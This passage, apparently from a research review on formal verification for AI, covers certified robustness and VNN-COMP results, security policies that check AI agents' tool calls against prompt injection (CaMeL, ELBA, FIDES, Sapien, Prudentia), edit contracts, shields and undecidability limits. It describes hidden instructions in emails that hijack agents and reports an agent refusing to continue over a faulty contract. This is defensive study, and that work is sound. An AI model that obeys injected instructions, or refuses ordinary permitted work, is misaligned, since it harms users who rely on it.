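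Some published results are also too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers who train networks with interval bounds commonly tune the training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method they tried did worse on CIFAR-10. They also found little progress at 8/255, where the oldest method they tested, properly tuned, still gave some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

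### The cost per prediction

| Method | Cost of certifying one prediction |
|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network | One run of the network |
| Interval bounds | Up to about four runs |
| Randomized smoothing | About 10,100 runs |
| Verifier that splits cases | From under 10 seconds to more than 1,000 |

Several groups have made smoothing more efficient. The Gaussian mixture method runs 9 to 12 times as fast as the best methods that use an image generator. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation almost tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise from a simplified, linear version of the network. Its certificates seem to depend on this version closely matching the real network, an assumption that ordinary smoothing doesn't need.

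Giving verifiers more time to search brings little benefit. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. For one training method, this reduced the total running time from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which networks performed best.

#### Network sizes in VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. In each task, a verifier must prove that a network has a given property or find a counterexample within a time limit. In 2026 the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The time limit was 20 seconds for the simplest language tasks and averaged 20 minutes for the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16.

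The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of the tasks are small or specially adapted, so this result doesn't show that it could certify 94% of an everyday network's predictions. For example, the designers of the two image transformers shrank them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Some VGG-16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

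When a tool reports that a property holds, the competition doesn't require a proof that others could check, so users also have to trust the tool. The organisers penalise mistakes heavily, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or left out a counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers hope to require proofs eventually. Proofs would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 tasks settled.

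### Why the accuracy falls

Loose bounds may cause some of the loss, since a verifier can fail to prove something true. Training may also contribute, because developers favour networks that are easy to bound, and these may be worse at recognising images. Some of the loss may also come from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog lie within the radius of each other, no classifier can be right about both and robust at both.

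Melis and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating these causes. They trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The first version was trained on attacked images. The second learned from the first and was also trained to keep its interval bounds tight.

| Training and measure | Changes of 2/255 | Changes of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks: clean | 88.7% | 73.6% |
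| Trained against attacks: under attack | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Trained against attacks: certified | about 0% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification: clean | 79.2% | 53.7% |
| Trained for certification: under attack | 68.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained for certification: certified | 65.1% | 35.8% |

The first version resisted attacks on 72.4% of the images at 2/255, but the verifier proved robustness for none of the ten images it tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For an ordinary robust network, the difficulty is therefore almost entirely in obtaining proofs. Training for certification largely removes this difficulty, leaving a gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy of only 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255. However, it lowers clean accuracy by 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255.

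The networks in the VNN-COMP report show the same pattern. At 8/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 21.7 points below its clean accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on images accounting for only 1.3 of those points, so it must have found a harmful change for the other 20.4. At 2/255, time limits account for 6.6 points of a 17.5-point gap. In a wider version of that network, they account for 14.3 points of a 25.1-point gap, which suggests that larger networks of this type may be more robust than anyone can currently prove.

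Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds consistently produces worse networks than training with crude intervals. One explanation is that tight bounds change abruptly as the network learns, which makes training harder.

#### How much of the conflict is real

Training a network to be robust can reduce its accuracy even without a guarantee. The first version of Melis and colleagues' network produced no certificates, but its accuracy on unaltered inputs was 15 points lower when it was trained to withstand input changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255.

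But more data and larger networks can improve both clean and certified accuracy, which means that much of the present loss doesn't come from a fixed trade-off between them. Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set of one LipNeXt network. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Doubling the size of the network raised them again, to 92.7% and 81.7%.

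These gains require increasing amounts of data and computation. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training data adds about five points of certified accuracy. They also report that the best network without certificates, trained on 300 million generated images, keeps 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255. Its developers estimate that this accuracy would level off at about 90%, which would take roughly a billion times as much computation to reach. If they are right, a real conflict between accuracy and robustness explains at most about ten points of the loss at this radius. The difference between 74% under attack and SortNet's 40% with certificates has other causes.

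In theory, certifiable networks can be very capable. Some types of 1-Lipschitz network can approximate any function with a single output that changes no faster than its input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a similar result for interval bounds, but the construction probably needs an exponentially large network. The theorems also don't show how to train such networks.

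### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, it can receive a valid certificate that it will give every similar image the same wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes such cases only because the researchers already know the correct labels.

A certificate also does not cover changes outside its radius, which may be tiny by everyday standards. One set of VNN-COMP tasks covers movements of a robot's camera as it films an object, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A certificate for small changes in brightness does not cover a photograph taken from another angle.

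Faults in the certifying program can make a certificate worthless. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray used Dafny to verify such a program and found exploitable errors in an existing one. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on most of them. Such errors can come from rounding, or from a common shortcut that underestimates a network's sensitivity and so makes the radius too large.

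### Certificates for language models

Language models are harder to certify than image classifiers. Standard attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to each other, has no upper limit on its sensitivity, so the 1-Lipschitz approach doesn't apply directly. Text also changes by whole letters or words, which requires a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a method that measures distance in edits and certifies, in a single run, how many edits can be made to a text without changing the classifier's answer.

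VNN-COMP includes a language task that avoids most of the difficulty. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 parameters classifies them, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks every point in a box that contains several rewordings of the sentence. The proof covers only the small network, so there is no guarantee for a rewording that the language model places outside the box.

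*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to large language models to certify that replacing words with synonyms won't change a prediction. It reports guarantees that cover larger changes and take less computation than those of earlier methods, which needed many repeated samples. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) works with Mamba, a type of sequence model without attention, and derives bounds that hold for inputs of any length. In its strictest test, it could not certify any answers from ordinarily trained models. After a change to the training, accuracy on unaltered inputs and certified accuracy were almost the same, at 73% to 74%.

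*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to generated text, including the commands that AI agents send to other software. Its guarantees concern tampering with the training data, so they don't cover altered prompts.

Stability is also a poor requirement for open-ended answers, because two differently worded replies can both be right, and a model that gave the same reply to every question would be perfectly stable. Statistical guarantees for text avoid this problem by limiting how often answers are wrong.

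## What is lost when every action of an agent must pass a check?

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or pays a bill. A check on these calls usually tests whether the agent has permission to make them. The specification, which developers call a policy, states what the agent may do, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it. Developers use policies mainly to defend against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that an agent will obey them.

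In published tests, policies have prevented software agents from completing between a few per cent and about two thirds of their tasks, depending largely on how strict the policy was. A checker for machines that act in the physical world also needs a model of their surroundings, and researchers disagree about how often anyone can supply one.

### How CaMeL checks a tool call

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two language models. One plans the task but never sees outside data, and the other reads that data but can't call tools. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague, Dana.

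1. The planning model reads only the request and writes a short program: fetch the emails, have the other model summarise them, send the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The second model writes the summary, which the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and its permitted readers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how such labels combine. If Ann, Bob and Dana may read one email, and Bob, Dana and Eve may read another, only Bob and Dana may read a text derived from both.
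4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the policy. If the policy lets a message go only to people who may read everything in it, and one of the emails was private, the message to Dana fails the check.

An instruction hidden in an email can still spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The components that must be trusted include the labels, the tools and the planning model.

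### Task success with and without policies

AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on the 21 Slack tasks. An ELBA agent writes programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have, and a type checker rejects any program whose type breaks the rules. The agent may look at a result before writing its next program, but reading untrusted data reduces its permissions. The table gives the number of tasks each system completed at the first attempt, with no attacks.

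| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Across the four models, policies reduced CaMeL's total from 61 to 20 and ELBA's from 64 to 37, net losses of 67% and 42%. Even with its policies off, CaMeL plans without seeing any data, so its loss compared with a fully unrestricted agent could be larger. The Slack tasks may also be unusually hard for these systems. Kolluri and colleagues report drops of up to 30% in earlier AgentDojo tests of such defences.

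Even without the policies, all four models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attacks, so the policies at first seemed to bring no benefit. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a worst case for ELBA, in which any agent that read a hidden instruction obeyed it. There, the policies reduced the number of successful attacks from 894 of 2,940 to zero, but they also reduced the number of runs in which the agent finished the user's own task from 2,132 to 1,295.

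### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The summary for Dana is easy to plan in advance because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a system called FIDES, contrasts this kind of task with one whose steps depend on the data. A user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner then needs information from an untrusted email before it can choose the next step.

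FIDES handles this by having an isolated model give the planner only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. An attacker could still cause a false yes, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. The policy has to permit this small influence, since a rule against any untrusted influence would block the event.

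A request to "do everything on the to-do list in this email" is much harder. The list could contain any action, so the user has in effect asked the agent to obey text that the policy treats as untrusted.

### Policies written for one task

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows how much the choice of policy affects task completion. With the same enforcement program, GPT-4o agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a different policy based on tracking where data came from.

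Google's *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a language model write a new policy for each request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and a hijacked agent could then pay anyone any amount. Sapien's policy requires the agent to fetch the list of transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. The model that writes the policy is given only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email can't influence it.

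With Sapien, four recent models each completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy. Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, and on 20 of its tasks the same models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. Tiffany and colleagues had removed a tool that runs arbitrary Python code from all the agents, including those with no policy. A few tasks would have used that tool, so the comparison leaves out any effect of removing it.

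Most of Sapien's losses came from guesses about data that the policy writer couldn't see. In one case the policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". An agent can often find another route after a refusal. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of blocked calls within one retry. But on AgentDojo, the blocked call was usually the action the user wanted, and 11 of the 20 runs with a blocked call failed.

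Sapien's guarantee is weaker than ELBA's. Assuming the agent was fully hijacked, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% of those in Toolathlon. Most of the remaining attacks changed the content of a message or file, which a simple program can't judge. A language model also decides the content of each policy, so the model is part of the trusted base.

The overhead was moderate on long tasks. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien and 548 without, an increase of 24%. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, but the agent made up some of that time because it needed about 20% fewer steps with Sapien on tasks it solved both ways. It seems to have needed fewer steps because the policy set out their expected order.

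### Asking a person instead of failing

Many real agents already stop for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read. Kolluri and colleagues therefore object to counting every blocked call as a failure. Counting that way compares an agent that never gets help with one that acts as though a person had approved everything.

The paper that introduced the agent Prudentia proposes counting the approvals an agent needs. By this measure, a policy can help, because the agent has to ask only about calls that the checker can't clear. On AgentDojo, basic label checking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia, which knows the policy and plans around it, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It also completed up to 9% more tasks when nobody was available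 to approve anything.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Approvals let the agent complete tasks the checks would otherwise block, but they take the user's time. They also make security depend on the user's judgment, because approving a malicious email also approves whatever follows from it.

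### Agents that work through a screen

An agent that clicks and types normally looks at the screen before every step, which makes planning in advance much harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests advance planning for such agents, without adding policies. The planner writes a program with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner, and a separate model looks at the screen and reports which branch applies. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

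Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks when it could look at the screen freely. Under the restriction, it solved 31 of these at the first attempt, a coverage loss of 72%, and 62 within five attempts. Achieving the 62 in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt. An unrestricted agent would probably fail some of the 109 on a second run, so the comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat. Within five attempts, the restricted agent solved 11 of 12 code-editing tasks, the best result for any type of task, but only 4 of 13 spreadsheet tasks.

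UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% without the restriction and 29.0% with it, but the restricted model had up to three attempts. With the restriction but only one attempt, it would have scored about 22%, so the extra attempts account for the gain.

### Contracts for editing documents

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) checks an agent's changes to documents. A language model turns each instruction into a contract that specifies the version of the document, the files the agent may change, the maximum number of lines it may change and the passages that must remain. For an instruction to change a paper's title, the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and the section labels. A fixed program compares the finished edit with the contract before saving it.

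A second language model can review the contract before the agent starts. In the main test, agents completed 46 of 48 edits both with and without this reviewer. They completed only 44 with contracts the researchers wrote by hand, partly because a very tight contract can make an agent give up. The fixed check applied in all three cases, so these figures measure how the reviewer affected completion, not how the check did.

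A stress study with 30 tasks, three models and two repeats included agents without contracts. The researchers planted a fault in each task, for instance by deleting a protected passage after the agent had prepared its edit.

| Method | Successful edits (of 180) | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 46 | 132 |
| Merging with Git, a standard version-control tool | 53 | 123 |
| Contract, no reviewer | 161 | 0 |
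| Contract and reviewer | 151 | 0 |

The check more than tripled the success rate because it alerted agents to the faults so they could repair them. Such faults are rare in ordinary editing, so the benefit there would be much smaller. The study can't show whether contracts would then cause a net loss. The reviewer's ten fewer successes are a drop of 5.6 percentage points. The main test can't confirm a loss of that size, since its results are consistent with an effect between an 8-point loss and a 10-point gain.

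Some contracts also blocked the edit the user wanted. In one task, the line with the old title ended in a comment, and the contract protected the whole line, including the title the agent was supposed to replace. One agent refused to continue. Another kept the old title inside a comment, and its edit failed the test.

### Shields and fallback controllers

A software agent can usually stop safely when a check fails, but a moving robot or aircraft can't, so its checker needs a safe action to use instead. A *shield* tests each action that a controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. In a related design, a monitor switches to a simpler *fallback controller* before the machine leaves the region where the fallback can keep it safe. Ammann describes systems of this kind, in which a certificate covers the main controller, monitor and fallback together. The main controller can then be a neural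 network that nobody can verify.

The speed lost to a shield depends on its model of the machine. Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a wall and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. From speed v, with braking b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Ignoring reaction time, the shield can therefore allow any speed up to

√(2 × 2 × 4) = 4 metres per second.

If the designers allow for a wet floor, on which the robot brakes half as hard, the limit becomes √8 ≈ 2.8 metres per second. On a dry floor, the robot then has to move 29% slower than it safely could. But if the floor is icy and braking falls to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 8 metres to stop from 2.8 metres per second and hits the wall, although every action passed the check. A more cautious model keeps the robot safe in more conditions, but slows it further below the safe speed when braking is better than the model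 assumes. The shield doesn't slow the robot when the controller would have stayed below the limit anyway.

A shield can also help a controller learn. A robot that learns by trial and error learns little from an attempt that ends in an early crash. A shield prevents the crash, so the robot can practise the rest of the task. But the training has to record when the shield intervened. Otherwise the robot may learn that its unsafe choices work well, and it will then depend on the shield.

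### Can anyone prove that a physical action is safe?

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) calls for proofs that the laws of physics make harm impossible, even if a far more intelligent adversary tries to cause it. In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that such proofs cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world. A proof is about a mathematical model, so it protects people only if the model contains the rules that govern what will happen. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. If he is right, an action could do harm even though a valid proof certified it as safe.

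Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, disputed the claim about physics. Physicists have a theory that covers everyday events, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and design rules based on them. Critics replied that knowing the basic laws doesn't mean being able to calculate with them. Nobody could work out from particle physics alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on approximations, each suited to one kind of problem, and add safety margins for what the approximations miss.

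Both sides can be right about a bridge or a robot, where generous margins make up for an imperfect model but reduce performance somewhat. Omohundro's other main reply, which also fits such cases, is that people don't need to verify every possible system, only to design new ones so that proofs about them are feasible. Omohundro accepts that replacing existing systems may be slow and dangerous, and concentrates on protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attack.

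#### The example of DNA synthesis

That reply doesn't help with things that nobody designed, such as the human body. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, gives roughly this argument against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to make DNA synthesis machines demand a proof that each sequence is safe:

1. To prove that a sequence is harmless to people, one needs a model of everything it could do in a human body.
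2. Such a model would have to cover the body's own genetic material, and biologists don't know what much of it does. Researchers recently found RNA in the human gut whose purpose is a mystery.
3. The model would also have to predict how molecules interact, which takes quantum chemistry far beyond anything now possible.
4. So the proposal assumes something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

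If the argument is right, a machine under this rule would make almost nothing, so the coverage loss would be close to total. A weaker rule could require only that a sequence doesn't match any known pathogen. A simple program can check that, but the specification would be unfaithful because it would allow new dangerous sequences.

A similar problem arises in software when the specification concerns harm to others. A programmer can prove that a program never leaks its own passwords, but proving that its requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of every database it might contact. Proofs are therefore much better suited to showing that a system withstands attack than that an action harms nobody.

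#### Letting AI do the proving

Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI systems to take over finding proofs. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and AI systems have since gone well beyond that. But this progress does not answer the objection about DNA, because the missing part is the model. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a framework built on a world model only moves the difficulty, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality.

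Hatfield-Dodds also thinks neural networks are far too large to verify directly, and doubts that ordinary software can match them at the tasks they do best. Tegmark's answer is to extract the algorithms that networks learn, as described earlier. In a small demonstration, a network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic method turned the learned algorithm into Python code, and a proof in Dafny showed that the algorithm works for all numbers. But addition has an exact specification and a short algorithm. For a task without a specification, such as recognising a cat, even perfectly extracted code could not be proved correct.

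### What ARIA set out to show

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was meant to settle part of this dispute by experiment. Its first plan, written before Ammann became director, addressed three claims.

| Claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A tool with which experts in other fields model systems such as power grids |
| AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | A learned controller with proven limits on risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
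| Nobody would use such AI | An organisation that runs it in production |

The second demonstration would have measured quality loss directly, and ARIA hoped it would show a gain. But for the economy as a whole, the plan's target was for restricted AI to yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, and its most optimistic scenario put the figure at 20%. These figures are assumptions in a simple model of when rival developers would agree to cooperate, not measurements, but they imply that even supporters expected to give up at least four fifths of the value for some years.

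ARIA had planned to award the £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals. It cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so a specialised team would have built abilities that were likely to arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no proposal would win.

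ARIA instead broadened the programme's modelling and proof tools to cover software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for data they once sent over private wires. A firewall's specification can deal with network traffic alone, so it doesn't need a model of the grid behind it.

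In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. Ammann's team explains that the programme had wrongly assumed developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. The team doesn't cite any failure of proofs about physical systems, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But the cancellation leaves the programme without a dedicated project to compare certified controllers with uncertified ones. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one that has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and is building mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

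## Are there tasks for which no checkable evidence can exist?

Some correct programs would fail the check even if the specification, the model of the world and the AI system were all perfect. Results from the 1930s imply that for any sound checker of what arbitrary programs do, some correct programs have no certificate the checker could accept. Such programs seem to be rare, and a developer can often replace one with a program that does the same job and can be proved correct. Certificate length is a bigger limit in practice, because for some true answers every known kind of certificate can be too long for any computer to read.

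### What the halting problem rules out

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a checker that must decide from a program's code whether the program may run. The program must never open a safe, which stands for any forbidden operation. If a program breaks this rule, the certificate is the number of steps it takes to open the safe, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and confirm the violation.

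A program that obeys the rule may have no certificate. Consider a program that runs some other computation and opens the safe when that computation ends. It obeys the rule exactly when the computation runs forever. If every program of this kind that obeys the rule had a certificate, we could find out whether any given computation ends, which no general method can do. We would run the computation while trying every possible certificate in turn, until either the computation ended or a certificate passed.

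Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program ends. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code, loops forever if D predicts that it will end, and stops if D predicts that it will loop. D is wrong about this program either way. A sound checker for the rule about the safe therefore can't be complete.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of program behavior that some programs have and others don't. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily confirm, for instance, that a program contains no instruction to open the safe.

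Gödel's incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that any sound proof system that has checkable proofs and can describe computations leaves some true statements unproved. This also follows from Turing's result that no general method can decide whether a computation ends. If Lean could prove every true statement of the form "this computation never ends", a search through Lean's proofs would be such a method. Gödel's completeness theorem, which Tegmark and Omohundro cite, does not contradict this, because it covers only statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. Some truths about the whole numbers fail in other structures that satisfy the same axioms.

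Some rules are even harder to certify than a prohibition, as Pérez-Acle shows.

| Rule | Does every violation have a certificate? | Does every compliant program have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

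A program can break the second rule by staying silent, if it publishes a number when given one secret but never does when given the other. An observer who hasn't seen a number can't rule out that it is merely late.

#### Deadlines and finite memory

A deadline makes the question answerable. A checker can find out whether a program opens the safe within a million steps by running it for a million steps in a sandbox. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the deadline, its prediction about that program is wrong.

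Finite memory helps in a similar way. A computer that has gone through all its states must repeat one, so a program that hasn't opened the safe by then never will. A list of the states would be a certificate, but even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Choosing programs that can be proved

These theorems rule out a method that works for every program. But a developer needs only one provable program for each task, and for rules of the form "never do X" there is a general way to get one.

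Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open when he wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture. But if the developer replaces the instruction to open the safe with one to stop, a checker can accept the program at once. If the conjecture is true, the new program does exactly what the old one did.

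The same change works for any safe program, because a safe program never reaches the forbidden instruction. The developer gives up only the assurance that the program won't stop halfway. That loss may be small for a data-processing job but is serious for an aircraft controller.

A timer similarly guarantees that a program will stop. But if the specification requires a correct answer every time, stopping without one violates it, so the developer must prove that the program finishes before the timer runs out. In this case the limit can cause a real loss.

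More generally, Pérez-Acle shows that a checker needs only a recognisable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. He also advises rule writers to require a visible event where they can, because a finite record of a run can confirm that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting" but not that it "never" does something.

#### How often the obstacle appears

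Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and nearly all of those broke the rule early. An 8-step test missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe programs, depending on length, while a 128-step test missed none. Another experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions. Sound methods determined whether a program obeyed the rule about the safe for 98.2% of them. For the rule about secrets, the methods did so for only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

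Exceptions are easy to construct deliberately. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle can write a safe program that the checker will never accept. The program searches for a certificate that would make the checker accept it, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept such a certificate, because the program would then open the safe, so the search never ends and the safe stays closed. For four simple checkers, each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

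Random programs are a poor model of useful software, but the evidence from real software supports the same conclusion. Most of the safe programs in Sun's collection that the Linux verifier had rejected had proofs, and Claude eventually proved every program in VeriContest. Weak specifications, imprecise analysis and limited searches explain the losses in those tests far better than undecidability does.

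### Which true answers have short certificates?

As in the earlier puzzle about x and y, an assignment that satisfies a set of demands is an easy certificate that the set can be satisfied, but showing that a set can't be satisfied takes a refutation. With 1,000 true-or-false unknowns, the assignment takes 125 bytes, while a refutation that listed every combination would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Clever reasoning often gives a much shorter refutation, but nobody knows a method that always does.

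A certificate is *short* if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates form the class NP. Some "no" answers have them too. For example, a loop with an odd number of nodes shows that a network can't be two-coloured. Most experts expect that some problems in NP lack such certificates for their "no" answers, but the question is still open.

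The same contrast appears in route planning. An AI system can easily show that a delivery route visits every customer and is 412 kilometres long, but showing that no shorter route exists may require an enormous certificate. A rule that accepts only certified outputs would allow the route but might block the claim that it is the shortest. The user could still ask for a route that is provably within a few per cent of the shortest, if a certificate for that is easier to find.

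#### P versus NP

P versus NP is the separate question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open on 28 November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). If all such problems can be solved quickly, then "no" answers also have short certificates, because a record of the fast method's run would serve as one. A proof that some of them can't be solved quickly would leave the question about certificates open.

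Such results may change little in practice, as one from October 2026 shows. OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which put the worst-case time for these true-or-false problems at exponential, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The new algorithm is faster than that on large enough inputs, so a record of its run is also a shorter certificate. But no computer could store a problem large enough to benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and demands.

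### Checking by asking random questions

A checker can confirm more claims if it can ask the prover randomly chosen questions. In 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how to confirm that a set of constraints has no solution without reading a long refutation.

For example, take the two demands "x or y" and "not x or not y", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression x + y − xy is 1 when the first demand holds and 0 otherwise, and 1 − xy does the same for the second. Their product, g(x, y), is 1 only when both hold. Adding up g over the four combinations of x and y gives the number of solutions, which is 2. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number is 0.

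1. The checker asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The correct formula is the constant 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 2, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 1 − 2x instead, whose values add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives −9, although the correct value is 1. The prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −9.
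3. The checker asks for a formula for g(5, y). The prover needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −9, and sends 5 − 19y.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 3, and calculates g(5, 3) itself. The result is (−7) × (−14) = 98, but the prover's formula gives −52, so the checker rejects the claim.

The lie can succeed only if the checker picks a random number at which the false formula and the correct one agree. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so the checker picks from a huge range and does all the arithmetic modulo a large prime. With 1,000 unknowns and 4,000 demands, a range of about 2⁶¹ numbers keeps the chance of a successful lie below one in 500 billion. The check takes 1,000 rounds, whereas a full table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

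Shamir showed in the same year that interactive proofs can confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. They don't help with the halting problem, because no amount of memory is enough to solve it.

Checking takes little computation with this method, but the prover may still need an enormous amount. To write the first formula correctly for 1,000 unknowns, the prover would ordinarily have to add up 2⁹⁹⁹ terms. Even an AI system that had found a clever reason why no solution exists might be unable to compute that sum. The guarantee is also statistical, and a record of the conversation proves little to someone who can't be sure that the questions were random.

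### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the arguments of Gödel and Turing to AI systems that may decline to answer. The final version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, presented at the FORC conference in 2026, replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". It uses these definitions:

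- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain. If it uses randomness, any answer it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

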